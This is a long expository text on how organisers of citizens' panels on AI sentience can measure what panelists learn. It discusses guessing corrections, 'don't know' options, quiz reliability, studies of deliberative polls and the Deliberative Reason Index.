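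People who are sure of a wrong answer cause a different error. They don't guess, so they inflate the number who were wrong both times and make guessing look less successful than it is. If 40 of the 90 people in that cell were sure both times, the guessing rate among everyone else would be 30/80, or 37.5%, and 48% of the panel would have learned the answer. A panel on AI could easily include such people, such as someone who arrives certain that every scientist rules out machine consciousness, or that none does.

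Partial learning pushes the estimate the other way. A panelist who has learned only that one option is wrong is more likely to guess correctly the second time, and the correction counts some of this improvement as knowing the answer. Cor and Sood tested for the opposite problem, partial learning that goes unrecorded, by comparing 51 two-option questions with 124 that had more options. They found no sign of it.

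### What the correction changes in practice

When Cor and Sood applied their method to real deliberative polls, estimates of learning rose by about 13%. The weighted averages in their supplement imply a somewhat larger rise, from 14 points before the correction to 17 after. So guessing doesn't account for the gains that organisers report, and if anything the usual method slightly underestimates learning.

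The correction matters more for comparisons between groups. In the uncorrected scores, men and women appeared to have learned different amounts. After the correction, that gap disappeared and the gap in what they knew before deliberating halved. One likely reason is that people differ in how readily they guess. If two groups know equally little, the one more willing to guess will score higher. An organiser who relied on uncorrected scores could conclude that the briefing had failed one group when it had worked equally well for both.

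Corrected estimates are sometimes lower than raw ones. When a quiz offers "don't know", a participant may choose it before the event and then guess correctly afterwards, which adds to the raw gain even though the participant learned nothing. This may have happened in a 2009 poll in Michigan, where correction lowered the estimate from 9.8 points to 8.8.

### Should a quiz offer "don't know"?

Researchers disagree about whether a quiz should encourage people to answer "don't know." To reduce guessing, Delli Carpini and Keeter told people that many others didn't know the answers either and that it was fine to say "don't know." This could hide knowledge if cautious people choose that answer when they are fairly sure of the right one. Cor and Sood cite research suggesting that only about 3% of people who know a fact say they don't.

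Miller and Orr would drop the "don't know" option. In a web survey, they compared encouraging it, discouraging it and leaving it out, and people scored highest when it was left out. They argue that omitting it removes psychological differences in who is willing to answer. But people may have scored higher only because they guessed more, so the result doesn't show that "don't know" answers had concealed knowledge.

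A "don't know" option also helps organisers judge how confident the other panelists are. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) finds that across 161 survey questions, the percentage of people saying "don't know" explains about half the variation in how confident the others were. If a third of a panel chooses "don't know", many of the panelists who did answer are probably unsure too.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap*, tested features of commercial polls that encourage guessing. They asked 1,253 people recruited online nine questions on politically charged facts, such as where Barack Obama was born and whether global warming is happening. They measured the partisan gap, which is how much more often people choose the right answer when it suits their party. The gap was 35 points on a version of the quiz that had no "don't know" option, did nothing to discourage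 guessing, and included background information and remarks such as "some people believe" the false answer. Removing the remarks made no real difference. When the researchers added "don't know" and asked people not to guess, the gap fell to 21 points. It was 22 points when they removed the background information as well. The fall therefore seems to come from the "don't know" option, the request not to guess, or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

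Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the partisan gap comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour. The wording of a question can widen the gap. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people, they asked whether unemployment had risen or fallen since the 2010 elections, and added a reminder either that Republicans had regained control of Congress or that Democrats had kept the Senate. The gap was about 16 points wider with the reminder about Democrats.

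Panelists could guess in a similar way about AI. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may pick whichever answer sounds friendlier to machine consciousness, and someone who finds the idea absurd may do the reverse. This would also undermine the correction for guessing, which treats a person's two guesses as independent. A person who guesses from conviction will probably make the same guess twice, and if that guess is right, it will look like knowledge.

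One response is to ask people how sure they are. Shen and colleagues had some participants rate each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and gave credit only for complete confidence in the correct answer. This roughly halved the remaining partisan gap. But the rule is harsh, because someone who rates the right answer 9 surely knows something and gets no credit. In a second experiment, which asked about an immigration order by Donald Trump, about 80% of people chose the right answer in the ordinary format, but fewer than 10% met the stricter standard, which also required them to rate every wrong answer 0. For a panel, reporting both figures would be more useful than choosing one.

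### Short quizzes and small panels

A short quiz is a poor measure of what any one panelist knows. With five questions of four options each, someone who guesses every answer has about a 10% chance of getting at least three right. If the questions are true or false, the chance is 50%. With fifteen four-option questions, the chance of guessing at least nine right, which is also 60%, is less than one in 200.

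Researchers often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, a common version of the formula is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the version of Shen and colleagues' quiz with the fewest encouragements to guess, *r* was 0.172, which gives an alpha of 0.65 for nine questions. With the same correlation, five questions would give 0.51 and fifteen 0.76.

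A reliable quiz can still measure the wrong thing. The version with the most encouragements to guess was more reliable (alpha 0.74) than the one with the fewest. Shen and colleagues suggest that people who guess along party lines do so on every question, so their answers are consistent even when they are uninformed. Scores from the version with the most encouragements were also the least closely related to education, interest in politics and voting, which the researchers used to check that the quiz was measuring political knowledge. Scoring by confidence was the most reliable method and produced the scores most closely related to those three measures.

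Checking whether quiz scores rise with education and interest would not work well for a panel. Education and interest predict what people have learned over many years, but a good briefing should also help people who started with neither, so the link between scores and education should weaken as briefings improve. Organisers would need to compare quiz scores with a measure closer to their purpose, such as how well panelists explain the issue to someone else.

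In *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, Luskin and Sood show mathematically and with simulations that the improvement in a person's quiz score is a weak indicator of how much they learned. Sometimes people with larger improvements learned less, partly because a lucky guess on the first quiz makes a person's later improvement look smaller. The score on the quiz after the briefing is a much better guide.

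Correcting for guessing is less reliable with small panels. An average citizens' jury has 34 members. If their answers followed the same pattern as the 400 panelists', about eight would be wrong both times and two or three would go from right to wrong. The estimated guessing rate would be 20% if two people went from right to wrong, and 33% if four did. Organisers of a jury would do better to ask more questions, with more options, than to rely on a correction designed for hundreds of people.

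### Recalling a fact and using it

In 2000, before Denmark voted on adopting the euro, a deliberative poll asked participants whether the country could still have an independent currency policy, including setting interest rates, if it joined. A participant could learn from one sentence of a briefing that the answer was no. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the participant could answer the harder question of what that would mean for Danish jobs if Denmark fell into recession while the rest of the euro area was booming.

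Closed questions can test more than recall. The Australian question about the president's role required participants to compare the proposed office with others. Organisers can also describe a case the briefing never covered and ask what follows from it. Even then, panelists choose from answers somebody else wrote, and they can pick the right one through good reasoning, bad reasoning or luck.

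## How much do panelists learn in a few days or weekends?

Taking part in a panel tends to increase people's knowledge and improve their reasoning skills. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs found this by combining 100 quantitative studies, published between 1980 and 2020, on ways of involving citizens in decisions. Those studies covered many subjects, so the overall finding does little to predict how much a panel on AI sentience would learn, or from which part of the event.

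Individual studies are more informative, although none of those below is about consciousness. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (*Considered Opinions*, 2002) tested the members of the first deliberative poll, which met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (*Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*, 2011) arranged online discussions of immigration between members of the US Congress and their constituents. Muhlberger and Weber (*Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*, 2006) brought Pittsburgh residents to a university campus to consider the future of the city's public schools. PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues (*Deliberative Public Engagement with Science*, 2018) had undergraduates on science courses read about and discuss nanotechnology, varying both the reading and the discussion.

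| Study | Subject and length | People | Comparison | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luskin and colleagues | Crime, one weekend | 301 | Only the same people's earlier answers | 8 true/false, before and after | Legal facts: 53% to 71% correct; general politics: no gain |
| Esterling and colleagues | Immigration, one hour online | 437 | 528 who only read a briefing, 1,257 who did neither | 6, before and one week after | 0.36 standard deviations above the readers, 0.61 above the rest |
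| Muhlberger and Weber | School policy, one day | 568, including those who did not discuss | People who read and then thought alone | 12 multiple choice, afterwards only | 73% correct on average; discussion made no significant difference |
| PytlikZillig and colleagues | Nanotechnology, assignments during a semester | Over 1,000 students in four studies | Students with other materials or discussions | Multiple choice and true/false, up to four times | Last study, multiple choice: 55% before reading, 79% just after, 69% at the end of the semester |

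The Manchester and Pittsburgh events are the most similar to a panel on AI sentience. An hour online with a member of Congress is much shorter than any panel, and science students don't represent the general public.

### Large gains on some facts and none on others

The Manchester weekend had about eleven hours of organised sessions, half of them in small groups. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% before the weekend to 80% after it. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%, though some of that 58% must have guessed correctly.

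On the other two legal questions, the share who knew that a magistrate's court cannot hold a jury trial rose by ten points, and the share who knew that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death fell from 85% to 80%. That fall may be due to chance, but the average gain of 18 points does not describe any of the four questions well. PytlikZillig and colleagues also found a decline when they asked students to tick the current areas of research in one branch of nanotechnology. On three of the five options, few students answered correctly at the start, and even fewer did later.

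Luskin and colleagues had no control group, so they can't rule out that participants learned about prisons from the news. They would count some of that learning as an effect of the event, because people who expect to spend a weekend debating crime start following stories about it weeks ahead. Scores didn't rise on questions about politics in general, such as whether Britain has proportional representation, which is some evidence that participants hadn't simply become better at answering quizzes.

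Esterling and colleagues have firmer evidence that the event caused the learning, because they assigned people to groups at random. Before the study, between 18% and 35% of people got each question right, roughly what guessing would produce. The briefing contained the answers but didn't draw attention to them, and the members of Congress didn't know that anyone would be quizzed. A week after the session, people who had read the briefing and taken part scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than people who had done neither, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to above 73% of it. On the question about how many immigrants were living in the country illegally, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

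Random assignment didn't rule out selection bias, because only 37% of the people invited to a session attended one, and those who attend may be quicker to learn than those who don't. Esterling and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that uses people's record of completing the study's tasks, so their estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions.

Researchers' choice of questions can also make gains look larger. PytlikZillig and colleagues wrote their first quiz from the reading material, then checked which questions best detected change between the first and last tests and used the results to improve later quizzes. This is a sensible way to make a test more sensitive, but it means that the later scores come from questions on which people were known to improve. Students may have learned less of the material the quizzes left out.

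### Reading or discussion?

Most panels combine reading, expert talks and discussion, so quizzes before and after can't show which of the three produced the learning. Muhlberger and Weber tried to find out. Their participants spent 40 minutes reading policy documents on a computer. For the next 90 minutes, some discussed the issues face to face, some discussed them online, and the rest thought about them alone. Everyone repeated the sequence after lunch.

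Neither kind of discussion had a significant effect on the final score. The quiz was hard enough to show an effect, since only 43 of 554 people answered every question correctly. Muhlberger and Weber also looked for groups that had taught their members particularly well and found none.

Muhlberger and Weber gave no quiz beforehand, so it is unclear how much people learned that day and how much they already knew. They argue that most of it was new, because the answers came from government and think-tank reports that few residents would have seen. People who opened more of the documents also scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.24), but keen people might have opened more documents and known more to begin with.

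Muhlberger and Weber describe similar evidence from an actual citizens' jury in Australia, studied by Goodin and Niemeyer. Its members knew more after the background briefings and the questioning of experts but gained nothing further from their own discussion, though a jury of 12 is too small to settle the matter. The nanotechnology students showed the same pattern in the last of the four studies, where their multiple-choice scores rose by 24 points straight after the reading, with no further gain after the discussion. But PytlikZillig and colleagues didn't give the next quiz until the end of the semester, so students could have learned something from one another and forgotten it by then.

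The immigration study seems to contradict all this. People who read the briefing and attended a session knew more than people who only read it, by 0.36 standard deviations. But they don't appear to have learned the facts during the session. The average session included correct mentions of about two of the six facts on the quiz, and people whose sessions covered more of them did no better. Attendees were 9 percentage points more likely than people who only read to have talked about illegal immigration outside the study, and 11 points more likely to agree that citizens have a duty to keep informed about politics. Esterling and colleagues conclude that most of the learning came from the extra attention attendees paid to the issue after the session.

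Timing could reconcile the two results. Muhlberger and Weber tested people the same day, before they could go home and read more, whereas Esterling and colleagues waited a week. If discussion teaches mainly by making people curious, a one-day event would miss the benefit, and a citizens' assembly with weeks between its meetings could gain a good deal. The results from the nanotechnology students weaken this explanation somewhat, since the students had weeks to follow up their discussions and showed no such gain, but a class assignment may arouse less curiosity than a conversation with one's own representative.

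The quizzes covered facts from the reading, and reading is a good way to learn facts. They hardly tested whether panelists could see what those facts imply for a decision, and discussion may be better than reading at helping people do that. So these results don't show that panels could do without discussion.

The way organisers present the reading seems to have little effect on how much people learn. PytlikZillig and colleagues gave some students a text arranged as arguments for and against, and others the same material arranged by topic. Some students also got prompts to think critically as they read. Neither the arrangement nor the prompts affected scores. In one study, students who read a less balanced text learned no less. The researchers find these results encouraging for organisers with little time to structure their materials. For a panel on AI sentience, the result about balance is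 worrying, because it suggests that organisers could not detect a slanted briefing from panelists' scores.

### Who learns less?

Luskin and colleagues expected the best-informed participants to learn the most, because people who already know a subject find new facts easier to absorb. They thought a ceiling effect would hide this on their own quiz. Esterling and colleagues tested the idea with a quiz so difficult that few people scored near the top. People who began ahead still finished ahead, but there was no sign that those with more general political knowledge gained more from the sessions. The estimated difference was close to zero, though the margin of error (−0.3 to 0.2 standard deviations) allows for a modest difference in either direction.

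On the 100-point final quiz in Pittsburgh, the most educated participants scored about 24 points higher than the least educated, other things being equal. Black participants scored about 9 points lower than others. Older people did worse than younger people, and men and women did equally well. Because participants took no quiz at the start, these gaps could reflect what people already knew, what they learned on the day, or how used they were to taking tests.

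People also did better if they felt personally responsible for forming their own political views, or thought that good citizens should discuss politics with those who disagree. They did worse if they thought good citizens should defer to authority. Muhlberger and Weber projected a score of 41 for a person whose demographic characteristics and attitudes all predicted low scores, and 62 for someone with the same characteristics but more favourable attitudes. Someone for whom everything predicted a high score would get 94. Few real people fit these combinations exactly, but they show that an average of 73 can hide large differences between panelists, whose votes would count equally if a panel like this one voted.

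*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025), the largest study of who learns, tested ordinary voters, not panelists. It pooled 13 experiments with 10,872 respondents on Citizens' Initiative Reviews, which Oregon and several other US states have held since 2010. In each review, a panel of some 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days examining an upcoming ballot measure, then writes a one-page statement for other voters. Some respondents read a panel's statement, and others read the official voter guide or nothing. All of them then judged whether a series of factual claims were true and said how sure they were.

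Readers of the statement gave more accurate answers, and they benefited about equally whatever their sex, age, education or interest in politics. Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white readers. Among white respondents, the share of answers that were both correct and confident was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with 7 points among Hispanic respondents. Middle-income readers gained slightly more than those with higher or lower incomes.

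Ársælsson and Gastil tested two possible reasons for the ethnic gap, lower faith in public deliberation and differences in prior knowledge, and neither explained it. They suggest that some readers may doubt whether a small and mostly white panel considered their concerns. That explanation is unlikely to apply in the same way to panelists, who can raise their concerns in the room. So an organiser can't use the experiments to predict which panelists will learn less than the others. The experiments are more relevant to Lafont's worry about people outside the panel, because they show that a panel can use a single page to pass on some of what it learned.

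### What people remember later

Forgetting the facts within a year may not matter much in a deliberative poll, since members give their final answers at the end of the weekend. It matters more in a citizens' jury, and most in a citizens' assembly, because weeks or months pass between the first and last meetings. An assembly might hear from neuroscientists in spring and vote in winter.

There is little evidence on how much of what panelists learn would last. The nanotechnology students gained 24 points on multiple-choice questions but lost 10 of them within weeks, by the end of the semester. Their true-or-false scores barely changed, from 82% after the reading to 83% at the end, perhaps because recognising a true statement is easier than picking the right answer from several. But in an earlier study in the series, one set of true-or-false scores fell from 76% at the start of the semester to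 73% at the end.

Luskin and colleagues interviewed the Manchester participants again about ten months after the event. The participants had improved on the general politics questions, where the weekend itself had made no difference. Luskin and colleagues think the event gave people a lasting interest in politics, which would fit what Esterling and colleagues found about attention. But without a control group, it is hard to separate this effect from that of ten months of ordinary news. Luskin and colleagues give no figures for the later interview and don't report whether people still knew the facts about prisons.

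An assembly that tested its members straight after the briefing would probably overestimate what they knew when they voted. It could also miss things they had learned in between.

### Polls about AI

Deliberative polls on AI reveal less than one would hope about how much a panel on AI sentience might learn. Arnesen and colleagues held theirs in Norway in June and September 2022, with 118 participants and 89 controls. They report in *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) that participants became more supportive of using AI in public services after acquiring more knowledge about the specific uses. The questions behind this finding, which appear in a supplement, asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, of how the authorities decide where refugees will live, and of how the welfare agency chooses people on sick leave for a meeting about returning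 to work. The answers ranged from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge".

Participants' average rating of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the controls' barely moved. Participants' support for using AI in the three decisions rose by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. They may well have learned a lot, but the self-ratings show only that they felt better informed. The group was also better educated than the random sample of roughly 24,000 people from which it came. Of the 207 people who took part, including controls, 61% had been to university or college, compared with 37% of the sample.

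Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents provided some evidence about factual knowledge, and the gains were as uneven as in the crime poll. Stanford's US poll of October 2025 also had a control group, but a control group can help show what people learned only if both groups answer factual questions. Comparing their answers to policy questions shows how opinions changed.

### Facts that can be looked up and questions that can't

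Nearly all the measured gains are in knowledge of facts with a recorded answer, like the size of a prison population or the rules for citizenship. A briefing on AI sentience would include some facts of this kind, such as what global workspace theory claims or what share of surveyed AI researchers expect conscious machines by 2100. Panelists might learn these more slowly than facts about crime or schools, because they would have less everyday experience to connect them to. Judging by the Manchester evidence, the gain on a given question could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points.

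The main claims in the briefing would be harder to test. The crime poll's questionnaire included three disputed factual claims, including one that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals. Luskin and colleagues couldn't mark the answers right or wrong, so they recorded how far people agreed and listed the result with the opinions on policy. Agreement rose slightly over the weekend. The claim that software on an ordinary computer could be conscious can't be marked right or wrong either. If agreement with it rose from 40% to 60% during a panel, nobody could say whether the members had learned something or been misled.

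Organisers can partly avoid the problem by asking what a theory's supporters believe rather than whether the theory is true. For example, the question of whether integrated information theorists look at a machine's hardware or its program has a correct answer. Panelists could probably improve on such questions at about the same rate as on other facts. That improvement would show recall, and some ability to contrast theories if the questions compared two of them.

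Application and limits are much less certain to improve along with them. In Pittsburgh, quiz answers fell into two groups, one about the policy options and one about statistics. People who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.61), but the two could change separately. Muhlberger and Weber used flags in the room and the word "Citizen" on name tags to remind some participants to think of themselves as citizens. The reminders seem to have improved knowledge of statistics by nearly ten points but made little difference to knowledge of the options. This evidence is thin, as only two questions covered statistics, but it is a reason not to assume that improving one kind of knowledge improves the others. PytlikZillig and colleagues point out that research on panels typically ignores structural knowledge, meaning a grasp of how pieces of information fit together. A panelist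 would need this knowledge to work out what a theory implies for a new machine.

Curiosity might also help panelists less than it did with immigration, where someone who looked up the law on citizenship after a session with a member of Congress would have found much the same answer in any reliable source. Panelists who look up AI sentience after a briefing will find well-known people contradicting one another, and may ask a chatbot which of them is right.

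## Does a change of opinion show understanding?

A panelist who scores well on a quiz may still vote without using anything the quiz covered. Organisers usually look at changes of opinion to find out whether a briefing affected what people decided. A large shift in support for a policy over a weekend does not by itself show that panelists now understand something they had missed before, because people can change their minds without understanding more. Panelists can also come to understand a great deal more and keep the same opinion.

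### Tracking opinions

Attitude questions in deliberative polls often use a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Asking them before and after the event shows whether opinions changed, but not when. The organisers of a citizens' assembly could also ask them between the expert talks and the discussion to see which of the two changed people's opinions.

Changes of opinion can be measured for the whole panel or for individual members. Suppose 50 of 100 panelists support licensing AI companies at both the start and the end. The net change is zero, even if 40% of the panel changed sides, with 20 supporters becoming opponents and 20 opponents becoming supporters.

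Counting individual changes can overstate the effect of a briefing, because people seldom answer a long questionnaire identically twice. Someone undecided between 5 and 6 may tick either. These variations mostly cancel out in an average, but each one adds to the number of people who seem to have changed their opinion. A control group that didn't attend the event shows how common they are. If 40% of the panel switched sides and 10% of the control group did too, the event can explain only about 30 of the panel's 40 percentage points.

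### Did learning cause the change?

Supporters of deliberative polls usually treat changes of opinion as a result of learning. In *DeliberationBench*, for example, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) argue that these changes reflect some gain in knowledge and some thought about the topic. The argument is stronger if the panelists who learned most also changed their opinions most, since learning then presumably drove the change. This pattern is better evidence than a shift in the panel's average knowledge and average opinion, because it shows that the same people learned and changed their minds.

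If the panelists whose quiz scores rose most also changed their opinions most, that is still not strong evidence of understanding. Luskin and Sood showed that the gain in a person's quiz score is a poor guide to how much they learned, so a ranking of panelists by learning will contain many errors. Careless answers can also produce this pattern even if the briefing had no effect. A panelist who rushes through the first questionnaire will get few facts right and give fairly arbitrary opinions. If the same panelist answers the last questionnaire with care, their quiz score will rise and their opinions will shift.

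A slanted briefing would produce the pattern too. The panelists who paid most attention to a one-sided account would learn the most facts from it and move furthest in the direction it favoured. Quiz scores wouldn't reveal the slant. Organisers could look for it by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving both halves the same material, with the speakers in a different order. If the final opinions depended on who spoke last, the speakers' order would be partly shaping opinions that should rest on the arguments.

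Social pressure may also change panelists' opinions. They may drift towards the majority in their small group, or towards its most confident member. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that private questionnaires reduce the incentive to conform. But someone who has adopted a view because everyone else at the table held it will report it sincerely even in private. Niemeyer and colleagues also warn that discussion can push people towards more extreme positions, which is one reason they don't accept opinion change as a sign of good deliberation. If organisers assign panelists to small groups at random, they can check whether members of the same group end up with unusually similar opinions. Such similarity wouldn't prove social pressure, because the members also heard the same arguments from one another, but its absence would be reassuring.

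Tired panelists who stop reading the questions can appear to have changed their minds. Suppose 80% of a panel supports a policy throughout, but by Sunday afternoon a fifth of the members are ticking "support" or "oppose" at random. Measured support falls to 74%. A control group would not correct for this, because its members answer at home and are not tired from two days of talks.

### Panelists who rightly stay where they are

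A test based on opinion change also fails people who understood the briefing but had no reason to change their minds. For example, someone might support licensing because they think even a small chance of mass suffering is worth guarding against. They could learn that no theory of consciousness is established and still support licensing for the same reason.

A survey about extraterrestrial life shows how much people's own beliefs can differ from what they know of expert opinion. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, asked 6,114 people whether intelligent life exists beyond Earth, on a scale from "definitely does not exist" to "definitely exists". The respondents then read that 58.2% of astrobiologists in a recent survey thought such life likely exists. When asked for the figure straight afterwards, 83.5% (5,106 people) picked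 the right answer, and this group then rated their own belief again.

Their beliefs barely changed, with the average falling from 4.53 to 4.46 on the five-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share answering "definitely exists" fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and the share answering "probably exists" rose by nearly as much.

Eldadi and colleagues interpret this as resistance to information, but many of the respondents had little reason to change their answer. About a third had already answered "probably exists", which is close to what the majority of experts had said. People who had answered "definitely" had more reason to reconsider, because the figure showed that experts were divided and that most thought such life only likely. On balance, roughly one in twelve of them became less sure. The ratings can't show whether the rest missed the point or had reasons they trusted more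 than a poll of astrobiologists.

The survey has other weaknesses. Eldadi and colleagues recruited people through social media, 95% of them already believed in extraterrestrial intelligence, and no control group rated its beliefs twice without reading the figure. The test of whether people had absorbed the figure was also easy, since it offered 58.20% alongside "under 30%", 30%, 80% and 100%. One person in six still got it wrong, although more than three quarters of the group had a degree. An organiser who relied on opinion change would have concluded that the other five hadn't taken in a number they had just identified correctly.

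### The Deliberative Reason Index

Some researchers therefore look at how panelists' opinions fit together rather than how far they move. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely agreement on reasons matches agreement on policies across pairs of panelists. The idea is that people who share an understanding of an issue may disagree about both the reasons and the policies, but should agree on one roughly as much as on the other.

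Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri, who developed the index, explain it in a chapter of *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (2022), edited by Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues. Panelists first respond to statements from the public debate, usually 20 to 40, covering both facts and values. For AI sentience, these might include "A program on an ordinary computer could feel pain" and "Human jobs matter more than the welfare of machines". They then rank five to ten policies, such as a licence for AI companies, a moratorium on certain research, a voluntary code and no new rules. Panelists do both tasks before and after deliberating.

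The calculation uses Spearman's correlation, which compares how two people rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If one panelist ranks five policies A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, A, B, D, E, the correlation is 0.7.

1. For every pair of panelists, calculate the correlation between their responses to the statements (*r*) and the correlation between their policy rankings (*p*).
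2. Find each pair's distance from perfect consistency, *d* = |*p* − *r*| / √2. On a graph with *r* along one axis and *p* along the other, this is how far the pair lies from the diagonal line where the two are equal.
3. For each panelist, average *d* over all the pairs that include them, and call the result *D*. The panelist's own score is (λ − 2*D*) / λ. Here λ is the largest average distance that is theoretically possible in a group of that size, which approaches √2/2, or about 0.71, as the group grows.
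4. Average the panelists' scores to get the score for the group.

In a large group, the formula simplifies to 1 minus twice the average difference between *r* and *p*. Flechtner (2026) uses this version in *The Deliberative Deficit*. Three imaginary pairs from a large panel show how it works.

| Pair | Agreement on reasons (*r*) | Agreement on policies (*p*) | Distance (*d*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
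| Ann and Bola | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Carl and Dina | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Eva and Femi | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Ann and Bola have similar views on the issue and want similar policies. Carl and Dina agree on the reasons just as strongly, but their policy rankings are slightly opposed, so at least one of them seems to be drawing an odd conclusion. Eva and Femi disagree about the reasons and the policies to the same degree. They get the best score of the three pairs because their disagreement about policies is what one would expect from their disagreement about reasons. The average score for the three pairs is about 0.27.

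A citizens' jury in Australia shows why this can reveal more than opinion change does. Its 12 members considered the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Before deliberating, they largely agreed that the forest and nearby reefs deserved protection but disagreed about whether to upgrade the road or close it. After they deliberated, their score had risen from −0.02 to 0.49, and a strong majority wanted the road closed.

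The jurors' views on the reasons had changed little, except on points where campaigners had spread misinformation. One of the statements was that laying bitumen on the track would benefit the environment. A juror who cared about the forest and believed this could sensibly support a better road, but would have to reconsider if they stopped believing it. A study that tracked only the jurors' concern for the forest would have found almost no change, while one that tracked only their policy choices would have found a dramatic change without showing whether it fitted the jurors' own reasons.

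### What panels have scored

In *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, Veri and Niemeyer (2025) collected results from all 22 panels for which researchers had calculated the index, with 427 people in total. Scores rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move a typical panelist from the middle of the starting scores to above about 81% of them. The rise was statistically significant in 14 panels and too small to distinguish from chance in five. Scores fell in the other three panels, and the fall was statistically significant in one of them.

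Few of these panels had control groups. An Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, probably the closest of the 22 panels in subject to AI sentience, did have one. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, the jury's score rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the control group's rose only from 0.43 to 0.45. But the jury started well below the controls and finished about level with them, so part of its gain could be a return to normal after an unusually low first score rather than an effect of deliberation.

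In 2024, Niemeyer and colleagues analysed 19 of the same panels to find out why some improved more than others. They rated each issue's complexity by how many options the panel could consider, how technical the subject was and how large an area it affected. They also used a five-level scale to rate group-building, which means activities at the start that prepare members to work together. At the fourth level, members draw up their own rules for discussion instead of receiving them from a facilitator. At the fifth, they also get training such as mindfulness exercises.

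Complex issues lowered scores unless strong group-building came first. This finding is useful to organisers of panels on AI sentience, which would rate high for complexity on all three counts. But Niemeyer and colleagues estimate that the harm from complexity disappears only somewhere above the fourth level of group-building, and the evidence there is thin. Only one panel reached the fifth level, and its issue rated 1.5 out of 4 for complexity. A later analysis by Veri and Niemeyer found that complexity did not consistently explain high or low scores, because panels on complex issues varied so much.

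Veri and Niemeyer looked for combinations of features that went with success or failure. Lay panels did well when they had group-building, plenty of time, no vote and little direct influence on policy. Results were weak in short panels with a vote, no group-building and little influence on policy. In Valsamoggia, Italy, organisers improvised a vote during a short event, and the score fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Veri and Niemeyer think an approaching vote leads people to defend fixed positions instead of working through the reasons.

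Birch's proposed panels on AI sentience would end with a vote, which is not necessarily a weakness. None of the 22 panels combined voting with group-building. Those that voted may have had poor results because of the votes, the lack of preparation or the shortage of time.

### Could a panel be coherent and mistaken?

The score does not depend on whether the panelists' beliefs are true. Suppose all the members of a panel have come to think that a chatbot's complaints of pain are good evidence that it feels pain. Those most convinced of this favour the strictest protections, and those less convinced favour milder ones. Agreement on policies would then match agreement on reasons almost perfectly, and the panel would score close to 1 even though its members had reasoned carefully from a mistaken belief.

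Niemeyer and colleagues see the absence of outside judgement as an advantage, because they can assess a panel without deciding what it ought to have concluded. They also doubt that experts could raise a score just by imposing their own view. The experts would have to offer a framework so complete and persuasive that it displaced all others, which is unlikely when panelists hear from different sides. Niemeyer and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Their defence is reasonable for a panel with a balanced briefing, but organisers would need to establish that the briefing is balanced.

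A panel can also score highly because its members held similar views from the start. Flechtner argues that coherence in such a group may show only that similarity. The warning comes from a study of 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, whose starting views were about a third as varied as those in human citizens' assemblies. Flechtner recommends measuring the spread of opinions alongside the index, which would also help with human panels, especially if members leave. At one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics walked out once they realised that their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that the group's reasoning then improved. Because the score can rise when dissenters leave, it should be reported with a record of who stayed.

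The index can also give a low score to people who understand the issue. Suppose Carl and Dina sort 30 statements in the same order, except that Carl puts "No computer program could ever feel anything" at the top and Dina puts it at the bottom. Their correlation on reasons is still 0.81. If they then rank the policies in nearly opposite orders, the formula scores them as highly inconsistent, even though that one disagreement is a good reason to want different policies. This happens because every statement counts equally. The problem would be less serious for an issue like a road, where many considerations each matter somewhat, than for AI sentience, where a single belief can determine which policies a person prefers.

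The choice of statements affects the score in other ways too. In their chapter in Ercan and colleagues' volume, Niemeyer and Veri warn that vague statements can make a group look coherent before it has discussed anything. Nearly everyone might accept "We should develop AI responsibly", for example. Niemeyer and Veri also warn that irrelevant or missing statements can make a group look confused. They advise particular care when an issue is complex or has had little public debate to draw statements from, and both are true of AI sentience.

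Random answers do not always score near zero either. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated groups that answered entirely at random and found average scores of 0.39 for 30 people and 0.68 for 100. This happens because the formula treats two correlations as consistent when they are close to each other, even if both are close to zero. Veri was testing a variant that correlates each statement with each policy across the whole group, so these figures don't carry over directly to the pairwise method. But the pairwise method has a milder form of the same fault. With 30 statements, panelists who answered at random would score a little above 0.1 if they ranked five policies and about 0.4 if they ranked ten.

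Tired panelists could therefore raise a group's score if that score had started low enough. Veri proposes a correction that discounts correlations near zero, and it made little difference to the results of five real panels in Switzerland. Organisers can at least compare a panel's score with the score that random answers to the same questionnaire would give.

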